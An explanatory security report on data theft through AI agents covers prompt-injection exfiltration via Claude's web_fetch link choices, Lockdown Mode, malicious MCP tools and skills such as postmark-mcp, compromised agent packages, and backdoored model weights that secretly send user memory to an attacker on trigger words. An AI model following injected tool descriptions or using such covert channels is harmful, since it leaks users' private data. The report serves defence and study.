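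Malicious code can leak data without influencing the model. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a skill whose script produced the report the user wanted and also contacted an attacker's server. Copilot Cowork's sandbox was supposed to block such connections, but the script could make them through a file service outside the sandbox. The attack exposed emails, files and chat history, and the stop button did not end it. PromptArmor reported the flaw on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on August 19 that it had mitigated it.

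Disabling the model's web tools would not have stopped that script. Restricting outbound channels helps against malicious code only if the restriction covers every program in the system. In August 2026, Willison wrote that he could not see how an AI check on an agent's actions would stop a malicious package.

The full argument therefore covers only theft by prompt injection, including cases in which a deceived user supplies the injected text. Two of its remedies, giving the agent less private data and closing outbound channels, also limit accidental leaks. They limit theft by malicious code too, if the restrictions apply to all the software.

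dyb objects that the trifecta is only a checklist, which tells engineers that a system is exposed but not which safeguard to examine. This is a fair criticism. Advice to remove the outbound channel is simple only until someone has to identify every action that an outsider can observe, as Anthropic found with its tool for opening web pages.

### The rule for Claude's web_fetch tool

Anthropic released the web_fetch tool to developers in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, it opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or search results, and not addresses that Claude composed itself.

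The rule works because, in a typical theft, the attacker instructs the model to build an address that contains the private data. That address has not appeared before, so the tool blocks it even if the model has been fooled.

Willison (2025) considered this the most useful part of the design, but pointed out that many applications paste text from outsiders into the user's message, and the tool accepts any address in that message. Anthropic also warned that some risk remained and advised developers concerned about exfiltration to turn the tool off, limit how many pages it could open, or restrict it to known sites.

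In July 2026, Ayush Paul reported another gap, which Willison (2026) summarises in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. The tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched. Although the page's owner writes these links, Claude chooses which one to open, and the owner can see that choice.

Choosing one of *n* equally likely links conveys log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among eight links conveys three bits. The bits from successive choices add up. dyb estimates that Paul's demonstration needed about 30 requests and conveyed about 143 bits.

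That was enough to reveal the user's name, home city and employer, which came from Claude's memory of earlier chats. According to dyb, Paul had never told Claude the city, and Claude had inferred it from the name of a school hackathon. Users who check their stored memories for sensitive facts may therefore miss some that the model can infer.

Anthropic fixed the problem by stopping web_fetch from following links inside fetched pages. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. The fix also prevents Claude from following links from page to page through a site's documentation.

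The fix appears to apply only to Anthropic's chat product. In November 2026, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch 工具*, still listed links from fetched pages as permitted by default. Developers can now turn off each source of addresses separately, so an application can accept links from search results and refuse those from fetched pages. The tool also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or API key, unless the system prompt or the user supplied it, but this check would not catch a name or a city.

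Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe similar behaviour in Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for developers. On October 7, 2026, its web_fetch tool began refusing addresses that had not appeared in the session, but it still accepts links from fetched pages. Since October 20, administrators have been able to turn web fetching off for a whole organisation or limit it to certain sites. Companies whose agents handle private data should check these settings rather than rely on the fix from July.

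OpenAI's ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address built from someone's private data is unlikely to be in the crawler's index. If an address is not in the index, the system prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI describes this check as one layer of protection against leaks through the address itself, and does not claim that the pages are trustworthy.

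dyb counts six disclosures between October 2025 and July 2026 in which researchers found ways to get data out of Claude products, and argues that every new tool adds more possible channels. If so, fixing them one at a time will always leave some open.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode instead turns off many of ChatGPT's outbound channels at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for enterprise, education and healthcare customers. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and smaller businesses on June 4. It is optional, and has these effects:

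- ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages.
- It does not retrieve images from the web, and may not display images in ordinary answers.
- Deep Research, which carries out long investigations, and Agent Mode, which acts on websites for the user, are unavailable.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, cannot use the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, though users can still upload them.
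- On personal and smaller business accounts, connected apps lose live access to outside services, and lose write actions that conflict with the mode's protections.

Stored pages close the channel because the request never leaves OpenAI's network, so the site's owner observes nothing.

The restrictions are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code applies them the same way whatever the model outputs. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, considers determinism crucial because an attacker might also fool an AI system that judged each request. OpenAI disabled some features because it could not give strong deterministic guarantees for them. The mode does not keep hostile text away from the model, so instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

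Lockdown Mode leaves several channels open. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every app, and administrators decide which apps and actions remain. OpenAI advises them to enable only trusted apps. It rates reading from such an app as less risky than writing to it, but reading can still bring in the sensitive data an attacker wants. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, so a developer who turns it on in ChatGPT has to restrict the coding agent separately. OpenAI says that data may also escape through unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques.

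Users with personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat, and an attacker could talk them into it. They can still share conversations with the mode on, and it does not change ChatGPT's memory or whether OpenAI may train on their chats.

The mode makes ChatGPT considerably less useful. Search results may be out of date or missing, and features for personal finance and shopping do not work. OpenAI says most users do not need the mode, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. His inference has some support in OpenAI's announcement, where the company says existing safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of some network features.

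In the furniture shop, Lockdown Mode would suit a clerk who uploads sales figures for ChatGPT to analyse, but not the job of answering Mrs Lind, which requires live access to the mailbox and permission to send email.

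## Malicious tools and skills that are handed private data

The furniture shop's email tool needs the full text of every reply it sends. Someone who wants to read the shop's mail could therefore write an email tool, publish it for free and wait for the shop to install it. Every reply would then pass through the attacker's code in normal use, so the attacker would not have to fool the model or break into anything.

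### What an installed tool can see

When the model calls a tool, the tool receives the arguments, which are the values the model fills in, such as a recipient and a message. A hosted tool normally receives nothing else. A local tool may also be able to read the clerk's documents and saved passwords, and any keys the shop gave it for logging in to other services.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ContextLeak* that a tool typically cannot see the user's request or the conversation unless the model includes them in a call. Data the agent keeps between sessions, such as its memory and list of tools, is more exposed. It usually sits in files or databases, which a local tool with the agent's file access can read unless the agent encrypts them.

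A malicious skill can reach further, because the model may carry out the skill's instructions with the agent's other tools. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that such a skill can use the agent's files, command line and stored credentials, and act through accounts the agent is logged in to. How much a skill can access depends on the product, since some run skills in a sandbox.

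### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, maintains an MCP server whose code is public. In September 2025, someone with no connection to the company published a copy of that code as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent the publisher a blind copy (BCC) of every outgoing email, including any password resets, invoices and internal memos.

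Koi, which sells monitoring of software packages, found the change when its automated system flagged new behaviour in version 1.0.16 and its researchers read the code. The publisher did not answer Koi's questions but promptly deleted the package from npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

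Deleting the package prevented new installations but left existing ones running. Koi advised users to uninstall it and to replace any password or key that had passed through their email.

This tool was legitimate for only about two days before it turned malicious, although Koi wrote that a tool like it can be legitimate for months. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. The tool then copied emails for at least eight days, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to September 25. A company that waited a month before adopting any new tool would have avoided this one.

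The scale of the leak is uncertain. Koi reported about 1,500 downloads a week, but Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared, which is little more than one week's downloads at Koi's rate. Koi guessed that a fifth of the downloads were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Downloads are a poor measure of how many users were affected, because one developer or automated system can download a package many times, and some of these downloads were clean versions. Koi did not identify any affected organisation.

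### Why there was nothing to notice

In the earlier example of an unseen copy, the email tool's own code added a second recipient to Mrs Lind's reply. The postmark-mcp package worked the same way. Its users' transcripts would have looked identical to those from a harmless tool, so even a model very good at spotting fraud would have had no evidence of it.

The users were no more likely to notice. Any approval request would have shown only the model's tool call, which was correct, and an email's other recipients cannot see a BCC address.

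The extra address appeared in the tool's code and in the email service's records, and Koi advised users to search their email logs for it. Limiting which network destinations the tool could reach would probably not have helped, because the copies left through the same email service as the originals, and the tool needed that service to work.

### Tools that ask for the conversation

The publisher of postmark-mcp could read only what people sent by email. To obtain the rest of a conversation, a malicious tool needs the model to put it into the arguments. According to Jia and colleagues, such a theft has three conditions:

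1. The agent selects the malicious tool for a task.
2. The model passes the context to the tool as arguments.
3. The tool's code sends those arguments to the attacker.

Jia and colleagues write that earlier research had concentrated on the first and third conditions. Their own experiments measured the first two. They used tools with ordinary-looking names and descriptions that led models to choose the tools and give them far more data than the tools needed. The test tools' code did nothing harmful, since other work had already shown that a tool can forward what it receives.

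The main test used 200 simulated users with tasks in ten areas, including email, medicine and travel. Each user had several legitimate tools and the malicious one. The researchers tried to obtain the user's current request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools. The list of tools can reveal a person's interests or employer, and it helps an attacker decide what to target next.

For the request and the history, they measured how closely the arguments *A* matched the true context *C*:

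similarity = 1 − Lev(*A*, *C*) / max(|*A*|, |*C*|)

Here |*A*| and |*C*| are the lengths of the two texts in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Lev(*A*, *C*) is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. An exact copy scores 1. For the list of tools, the table gives the share of the user's tools that the arguments revealed. The researchers calculated both measures only for runs in which the agent chose the malicious tool.

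| Model running the agent | Request: tool chosen / similarity | History: tool chosen / similarity | Tool list: tool chosen / share revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 92% / 0.99 | 89% / 0.85 | 86% / 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% / 0.98 | 65% / 0.90 | 56% / 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% / 0.91 | 65% / 0.94 | 66% / 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% / 0.95 | 67% / 0.91 | 85% / 84% |

The researchers developed the tools against Qwen-3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, so the other rows show how well the attack worked on models it was not designed for. The attack's main obstacle was getting a model to choose the tool. Models that chose it usually passed on the request or the conversation nearly word for word.

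The attack was less successful against a commercial product, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. In those cases, the similarity was 0.77. This test had 20 tools instead of a handful and used a version of the attack aimed at the agent's memory, so the model may not be the reason for the lower rate. In the researchers' other tests, the attack became less effective as the number of legitimate tools grew.

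Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more faithfully. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-5.1 was much worse than GPT-4.1 at protecting the tool list, but the two protected conversation history almost equally well.

All of these rates assume that the user has already installed the malicious tool. The agent also tended to call that tool first and then call no others, so it rarely had results from other tools to leak. In the shop, the attacker would have received the clerk's request and the earlier conversation, but probably not a database record that the assistant had not yet fetched.

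How this kind of theft fits the two types of leak depends on where the tool runs. If the attacker hosts the tool, the model's call delivers the data, so the leak is through the model's actions. If the tool runs locally, its code still has to send the data to the attacker, so the leak involves both the model and the code.

### How the defences did against ContextLeak

Jia and colleagues gave four detectors the names and descriptions of 200 malicious tools and 200 legitimate ones. Three were general detectors of prompt injection, and the fourth was the part of Ant Group's MCPScan that examines tool descriptions. The detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious tools. They raised false alarms on no more than 2% of the legitimate ones, but this means little because they flagged almost nothing. The researchers attribute the failure to the absence of openly malicious instructions. Descriptions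 that ask for background information resemble those of many legitimate tools.

They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection, all based on Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The original model chose the malicious tool in 34–67% of cases. StruQ and SecAlign chose it in only 6–10%, but the quality of their arguments in ordinary tasks fell from the original's 3.55 out of 10 to 2.83 and 2.57. The third model, Meta-SecAlign, kept most of the original's quality but chose the malicious tool about as often.

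Jia and colleagues conclude that hardening a model makes it more secure but less useful. The evidence for this is thin because the original model picked the correct tool in only 18% of ordinary tasks, which makes it a weak basis for predicting how the same training would affect a model that uses tools well. The detectors' results are more troubling because companies often rely on detectors to screen tools before installing them.

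### Skills that turned malicious

OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* reports that attackers published 28 malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, between January 27 and 29, 2026, and another 386 by February 2. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and delivered programs that stole wallet keys and browser passwords. Trend Micro found a variant that also took files from users' Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

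The security company ESET later examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026, according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). The higher figure is roughly one skill in 300. By contrast, Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42, found malicious payloads in about 17% of early OpenClaw skills. The samples and definitions differ, so neither rate is a good estimate of the risk in any particular marketplace.

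Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes skills that began as harmless copies. On July 2, 2026, someone cloned the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a GitHub name that resembled the real one. By July 5, the cloned skills were on skills.sh, a marketplace owned by the cloud company Vercel, with their text still unchanged. On July 11, the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run a program. The program searched more than 100 places for credentials, including cloud keys, database passwords and developers' server login keys, and uploaded what it found.

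The instructions were in a separate setup guide, which an agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Someone who reviewed only the skill's main file would have found nothing wrong.

In July the same attacker published two Python packages containing similar code. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks and appeared in the marketplace's list of trending skills. They probably lasted longer partly because their harmful part was written installation instructions, which look much like those in a legitimate setup guide.

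TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* cites 1.7 million downloads in its headline. The marketplace showed more than 1.7 million installs by August 2, but Zenity Labs cautions that this total combines installs of several skills, often from the same repository, and does not count individual users. It also includes installs from when the skills were clean, so the number of victims is unknown.

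Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. Copies may remain on users' machines and in other projects. Zenity Labs advises users to treat the whole machine as compromised if their agent ran the malicious program, and to replace credentials if they can't rule out that it ran.

On November 26, the security firm AIR reported a second campaign, which used fake "improved" versions of popular Claude Code skills and plugins. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the fakes worked like the originals but also installed a trojan on Windows computers. The trojan could download further modules, including one that steals credentials. As with postmark-mcp, the product worked, so users had no obvious reason to investigate it.

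AIR counted 487 affected repositories. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), these include 413 forks (copies made through GitHub's copying feature), 20 genuine projects that the attacker altered with a stolen access token, and a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, which has nothing to do with agents. The figure therefore measures how far the malware had spread on GitHub, not the number of malicious skills or infected computers.

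The attacker's original account was gone by the time of the report, but the copies remained online. Zahn found one still listed on skills.sh on November 29, and three security scanners had passed it. AIR advises anyone who installed a fake to wipe the computer and then use a clean device to change every password and token the computer held.

### Why approval goes stale

When the shop approves a tool, it can judge only the current version. The publisher may later change the code, description or instructions under the same name, and unless someone has locked the version, the shop can receive the change without approving it. A tool's popularity is a weak sign of safety for the same reason. The cloned Paperclip skills gained installs while they were clean and kept their install counts after they turned malicious.

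The problem is worse for hosted tools because the shop may not learn that one has changed. With a local tool, the shop can refuse an update or compare the new files with the old ones. Anthropic therefore keeps reviewing the connectors in its directory after listing them, and it recommends treating any hosted tool outside the directory as untrusted.

Even so, local tools are not necessarily safer overall, because they may have access to far more of the shop's data. A hosted tool may be the smaller risk if it needs only an order number, since the operator can collect little. The shop benefits more from running code locally that it can read and keep unchanged when the tool handles every email.

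### What each precaution achieves

The easiest way to review a tool is to check who published it. Postmark had not released its MCP server on npm, so asking the company would have exposed the fake even while its code was clean. The same check would have worked for the Paperclip clones and the "improved" skills, which also came from someone other than the original author. It would not have protected users of the 20 genuine projects that the attacker altered with a stolen token.

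Reading the code can catch an impostor's later changes if someone repeats the review at every update. The malicious version of postmark-mcp differed from the last clean one by a single line, which a reviewer comparing the two would almost certainly have noticed. Reviewing a skill takes longer because the written instructions matter as much as the scripts, and the reviewer has to read every file.

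Automated scanners are a weak defense against malicious skills. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reported in June that deliberately malicious skills had passed the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh. Stricter scanning would also block useful software. For example, Anthropic's skills for Office files contain a workaround that would be alarming in a skill from an unknown source, and a scanner strict enough to block the workaround would block these skills too. Trail of Bits advises companies to keep their own collection of approved skills and to control who can add or update them.

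Version pinning means locking a tool to one exact release. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept a working email tool with no hidden recipient. But pinning doesn't help if the installed version is already malicious. Someone who first installed the Paperclip clones on July 12 and pinned them would have kept the malicious instructions. A pinned skill may also download other material when it runs, which pinning does not cover. Pinning also holds back security fixes, so someone still has to review and approve updates.

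A tool's argument schema lists the arguments it accepts and the form of each, so a narrow schema limits what the model can give the tool. If the shop's delivery tool accepts only an eight-digit order number, each call can convey at most log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6 bits, enough for roughly three characters of ordinary text. A tool like those in the ContextLeak experiments would need a conspicuous number of calls to obtain a conversation through such a schema.

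A tool's author normally writes its schema, so the shop has to reject tools that ask for unexplained background information or put its own narrower schema in front of them. The agent program then has to refuse calls that do not fit the schema. This does not work for email, because a message is free text. A narrow schema would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which took only data that an email tool legitimately needs.

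Anthropic recommends first running an unfamiliar hosted tool on fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage. The same test suits local tools. The shop could invent a customer, have the assistant email her, and check the email service's records for unexpected recipients. This would have revealed the extra address in version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, but would have found nothing in version 1.0.15.

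A trial can also show whether a tool collects more of the conversation than it needs. The tester puts a distinctive invented phrase into the chat, then searches for it in the arguments the agent sends to the tool. This also works for hosted tools, because the agent program can record what it sends, but the tester cannot see what the operator does with the data. Jia and colleagues note that some malicious code acts only under particular conditions while an agent is running, so a tool can pass a trial and still be dangerous. The shop would also need to repeat the trial every time the tool changes, and it may not know when a hosted tool has changed.

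## Compromised packages that read data directly

The postmark-mcp tool could copy only the emails that a model gave it to send, but a package inside the agent program can read everything the program holds. An attacker who controls such a package does not need prompt injection, because the model plays no part in the theft.

### What a package can reach

Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious update to the package that formats dates for the shop's assistant. Once the database tool returns Mrs Lind's record, the update can read it from the agent program's memory.

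A malicious package may be able to read an agent's transcripts, uploaded files and passwords on disk even if the package is part of an unrelated program on the same computer. Operating systems mainly separate one user's account from another's, so a program can usually open any file that the user who started it can open.

Operating systems often restrict programs from reading each other's memory, but they protect environment variables less. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, describes malware that searched the environment variables of up to 300 other processes for secrets.

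Agents also install packages themselves. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) cites measurements by the security company Bloom, which found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. These counts exclude the packages' own dependencies. Bloom benefits from high counts because it blocks unsafe packages for its customers, but even a much lower number would be more than most people could review.

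An attacker can also use prompt injection to get a malicious package installed. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a file, found in a Downloads folder, with instructions meant to make Codex install such a package. Once installed, the package's own code can read data directly.

### Packages that targeted conversations and files

On May 26, 2026, someone uploaded a malicious package called mouse5212-super-formatter to npm, disguised as a routine file synchronisation utility. According to Security Point Break's *‘Malware-Slop’ npm Package Targets Claude AI User Files*, which reports research by OX Security, a script that ran during installation copied the contents of a folder that Claude's working environment uses for uploaded files and generated outputs, then uploaded the copies to a GitHub repository. The folder could contain source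 code, contracts or customer data.

The package wrote a fake log of network connections, apparently to make the uploads look like routine diagnostics. But the attacker had left a GitHub access token in the code, which helped OX trace the stolen files.

Users downloaded the package an estimated 676 times. OX saw about seven batches of stolen files in the repository and thought that most were probably the attacker's own tests, which would leave at most three from real victims. The repository and the attacker's account are gone. OX advised anyone who had installed the package to revoke their GitHub tokens and treat the files in that folder as compromised. Claude users who never installed the package were unlikely to be affected.

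A fake Gemini package, also from 2026, targeted the conversation history of several coding tools. This history can reveal more than any single file because it may cover months of work on different projects and include passwords that passed through a tool.

### The MemOS and Claude Code compromises

Other compromises in 2026 targeted credentials or access to the machine. Credentials are short, easy to recognise and quick to send. They also give access to other systems, so an attacker with the shop's database password could read every customer's record without seeing any conversations.

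MemOS, an open-source framework from MemTensor, gives language models and agents a memory that lasts between sessions. In September, Zanki (2026) reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that its Python package and its npm plugin for OpenClaw had both been compromised. Both installed programs that sent developers' secrets to an attacker. Malicious code in a memory framework could also read what an agent has stored about its users, but Zanki's report is about the developers' secrets.

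On October 29, the attacker who had copied Cursor's old session records put a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The extension is an add-on that lets developers use Claude Code without leaving their code editor. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the tampered version was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and affected at most 5,000 users.

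That notice named one malicious release, 2.1.313. The Japanese edition, Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, was updated the next day. It adds release 2.1.312 and specifies the Windows and macOS versions, but it gives no number of users, so it is unclear whether the earlier maximum covers both releases.

The extension's first message to the attacker included the computer's name, the user's name and email address, and the names of environment variables, but not their values, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026). A variable's name can show which cloud service a developer uses, but the attacker needs its value to log in.

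The extension also tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computer, which would have exposed the user's files, transcripts and keys. Cursor says this step failed on most computers because the extension lacked administrator rights. Even on those computers, it added the attacker's login key and installed scripts that kept running after the user removed the extension.

Early accounts disagreed about where the extension came from. OpenSourceMalware initially wrote that an attacker had compromised the official extension. It said its copy came from Open VSX, a different marketplace, but cautioned in the same post that the copy's origin was not established. Cursor states that Anthropic did not develop the malicious versions and that it has no evidence of a problem with the official distribution. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* cites a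 post in which a member of Anthropic's technical staff also says that Anthropic's official channels were fine and that only Cursor users were affected. The companies that run the marketplace and make the extension are better placed to know than an outside analyst working on the first day.

Cursor removed the extension, shut down the marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service. It also got a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline. Affected users had to remove the login key and the leftover scripts, then change every credential that the computer could reach.

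### Two malicious releases of agent-framework

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its agent-framework package is a meta-package, which contains almost no code and mainly installs the framework's other packages. On November 17, 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of agent-framework, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Writing for Microsoft in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) says that the uploads were unauthorised and that the malicious code was never in the project's repository.

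The code ran whenever Python started in an environment with the package installed, even if no program used the framework. It read the environment variables of other processes, along with up to 60 credential files in the first version and up to 80 in the second. The files included login details for Microsoft's Azure cloud, code repositories and package registries. The malware also collected application settings from folders where companies commonly keep them. It sent everything in one web request to a public service that developers use to inspect test traffic.

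It also asked cloud services to issue new credentials. Automated build systems can often obtain these without a stored password, because the cloud provider already trusts the machine. Whether these requests succeeded is less certain than the theft of existing keys. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports that the security company JFrog found that one type of request was malformed, and that another company, StepSecurity, had not confirmed that any service issued a token.

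Users had little reason to suspect anything, since the malicious versions still installed the genuine core of the framework and applications went on working.

The first compromised version appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC. A scanner run by the security company SafeDep flagged it 22 minutes later, according to the company's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026). PyPI stopped serving that version, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded a second one at 21:08. SafeDep flagged the second version within four minutes.

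PyPI listed an account created on the day of the attack as a maintainer of the package. SafeDep suspects that this account uploaded both versions, but PyPI and Microsoft had not released the log that would confirm it, and nobody had explained how the account gained access. The account could still publish the day after the attack.

Microsoft advises anyone who installed either version to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild it from a clean copy. Removing the versions from PyPI did not delete copies that companies had already saved in caches, internal mirrors and prebuilt system images.

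### How many machines were exposed

Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives about 190,000 downloads a month and a window of roughly 45 minutes. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so if downloads arrive at a steady rate, the number in the window is

190,000 ÷ 43,200 × 45 ≈ 198.

Read gives 41,000 downloads a week, or about 183 in a 45-minute window. Read also says both versions disappeared ten minutes later, at around 21:30, which would make the window 55 minutes and raise the estimate from 198 to about 242. All of these estimates are close to 200, far below the monthly figure in most reports.

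The true number of malicious downloads could be higher, because the window fell on a Tuesday afternoon in the United States, when developers there were at work. It could also be lower, because the monthly total includes downloads of older, clean versions, and both malicious versions may have been unavailable for part of the window.

As with postmark-mcp, a download does not necessarily mean that data was stolen. Security companies and mirrors download packages without using them, and a firewall may block the malware's request.

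Read confirmed that the attacker was using the free tier of the inspection service, which captured at most 50 requests. The malware ran each time Python started, so one machine could send several requests, and the attacker probably received data from fewer than 50 machines. That is a small number for a package this popular, but the harm depends much more on which machines were affected than on how many, since a single build server may hold keys to a company's cloud systems, source code and package accounts.

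### Model weights as a dependency

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are also a dependency. Companies that run an open model on their own hardware often download a version that a stranger has adapted for a particular field. The publisher can train that model to misuse its tools without putting any malicious code in the file.

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested models that behaved normally until a question contained certain ordinary words from the model's field. The model then called the tool that reads stored information about the user, sent what it found to the attacker's server in a request that looked like a search, and still answered the question helpfully.

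The experiment used three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI. Zhang and Pei adapted each for live streaming, dementia care and AI education. They varied the number of words needed to trigger the behaviour. For each configuration, they asked 1,000 questions that contained the trigger and 5,000 general ones. The agents ran in a sandbox with invented user data.

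With a single trigger word, the models attempted the theft in 94.3–96.6% of the questions that should have set it off, and with five words, in 97.9–98.8%. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell by about 0.9%, so a company comparing models on quality would be unlikely to notice.

A company that logged tool calls might be more likely to detect the behaviour. Triggers of two or more words also set it off in 0.1–0.3% of the general questions, or 5 to 15 times in 5,000. A tester who ran that many questions and recorded every outgoing request could have found these cases, although an attacker could choose triggers that appear less often.

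Zhang and Pei also tested nine filters that many agents use on search results. Seven were rerankers, which sort results by relevance and discard the lowest-ranked. The other two, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, look for injected instructions. None could prevent the initial theft, because they examine search results only after the user's data has left in the search request.

The filters did have a chance to block the attacker's replies, which tried to make the agent get more information from the user. Replies with an explicit instruction got past the rerankers and an injection filter only 27–40% of the time. Subtler wording raised that to 81–87%.

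The paper estimates that an attacker could obtain about 7.8 of ten personal details over five turns of conversation with a cooperative user. The estimate falls to 2.6 if there is only a 50% chance at each turn that the conversation continues and the trigger persists. Both figures were calculated without testing real users, so they are weaker evidence than the paper's measured rates of attempted theft. The 7.8 figure is also doubtful because the paper's printed formula, applied to its own success rates, gives between 5.2 and 6.5.

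By the definitions used here, this is a leak through the model's actions, although a dependency caused it. The two tool calls appear in the transcript, whereas nothing the agent-framework malware did appeared there. But a model trained to steal data can do so without reading a hostile email or web page, so filtering untrusted content would not protect the shop. Zhang and Pei recommend limiting where search tools can connect, inspecting outgoing requests, and preventing one sequence of actions from both reading private memory and contacting arbitrary sites. They also recommend checking where a model's weights came from and testing how the model uses its tools.

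### Which precautions would have worked

Four common precautions are meant to keep malicious code from being installed or from running during installation. The table shows how they would have applied to three of the packages and to the backdoored models. The hash in the first column is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file.

| | Pinning to a version and hash | Checking provenance | Waiting a day | Disabling install scripts |
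|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse5212-super-formatter | Unlikely to help new users | No | Uncertain | Yes, at installation |
| Claude Code extension | Yes, for existing users | Yes, by comparison with Anthropic's copy | Yes | No |
| agent-framework | Yes | No, the genuine release had no signed record | Yes | No |
| Backdoored model | No | Only by excluding unknown publishers | No | No |

**Disabling install scripts.** Some packages include a script that runs as soon as they are installed. Package managers such as npm can turn these scripts off, which would have stopped mouse5212-super-formatter from copying files during installation. It would not have stopped the Claude Code extension, which had no install script and ran its malicious code when the editor loaded it, or the agent-framework malware, which waited for Python to start. Some legitimate packages need their scripts to finish setting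 up, so a company has to decide which packages to exempt.

A company can refuse to install any release until it has been public for a set time. A one-day wait would have avoided both the compromised agent-framework releases and the tampered extension. Scanners could catch such malware even if every company waited and there were no victims, since SafeDep found the first agent-framework release by analysing the file.

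The right waiting period is hard to choose. One day would not have helped with the cloned Paperclip skills, which stayed in a marketplace for three weeks, and a backdoored model might go unnoticed for months. Waiting also delays security fixes, so companies need a way to approve urgent ones early, ideally after confirming with the publisher that they are genuine.

Anyone who had pinned (locked) agent-framework to version 1.26.0 and left it there would have avoided both malicious releases. Microsoft lists three groups who may have received a malicious release: people who installed or upgraded the package without pinning it, automated builds that didn't pin it, and projects that accepted an automated update. Projects in the third group may have had a pin, but they lost its protection when they accepted the update.

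Pinning one package does not necessarily pin the packages it installs. SafeDep found that agent-framework 1.26.0 accepted any release below 2.0 of four other packages, and that the suspicious maintainer account could publish to all four. An attacker could therefore have reached even users who had pinned an exact version of agent-framework. None of the four packages had a new release after the account appeared, and Microsoft later said that the framework's other Python packages were unaffected.

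A lockfile closes this gap by recording the exact version of every package, including indirect ones. It can also record each file's hash. Someone who controls a marketplace may be able to put different code under the same version number, but the installer can reject the altered file because its hash won't match the recorded one.

The installer also has to make that check. In Plugin4Shell, a flaw from September 2026, software did not verify pinned versions, so a company that pinned its packages could still lack the protection it expected. The shop can test for this by changing one character in a harmless pinned package and confirming that the installer refuses it.

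**Checking provenance.** A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository and automated build produced a release. It can expose a release that an attacker built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password. But it does not show that the publisher is honest, since the person who made mouse5212-super-formatter could have published it with an accurate record.

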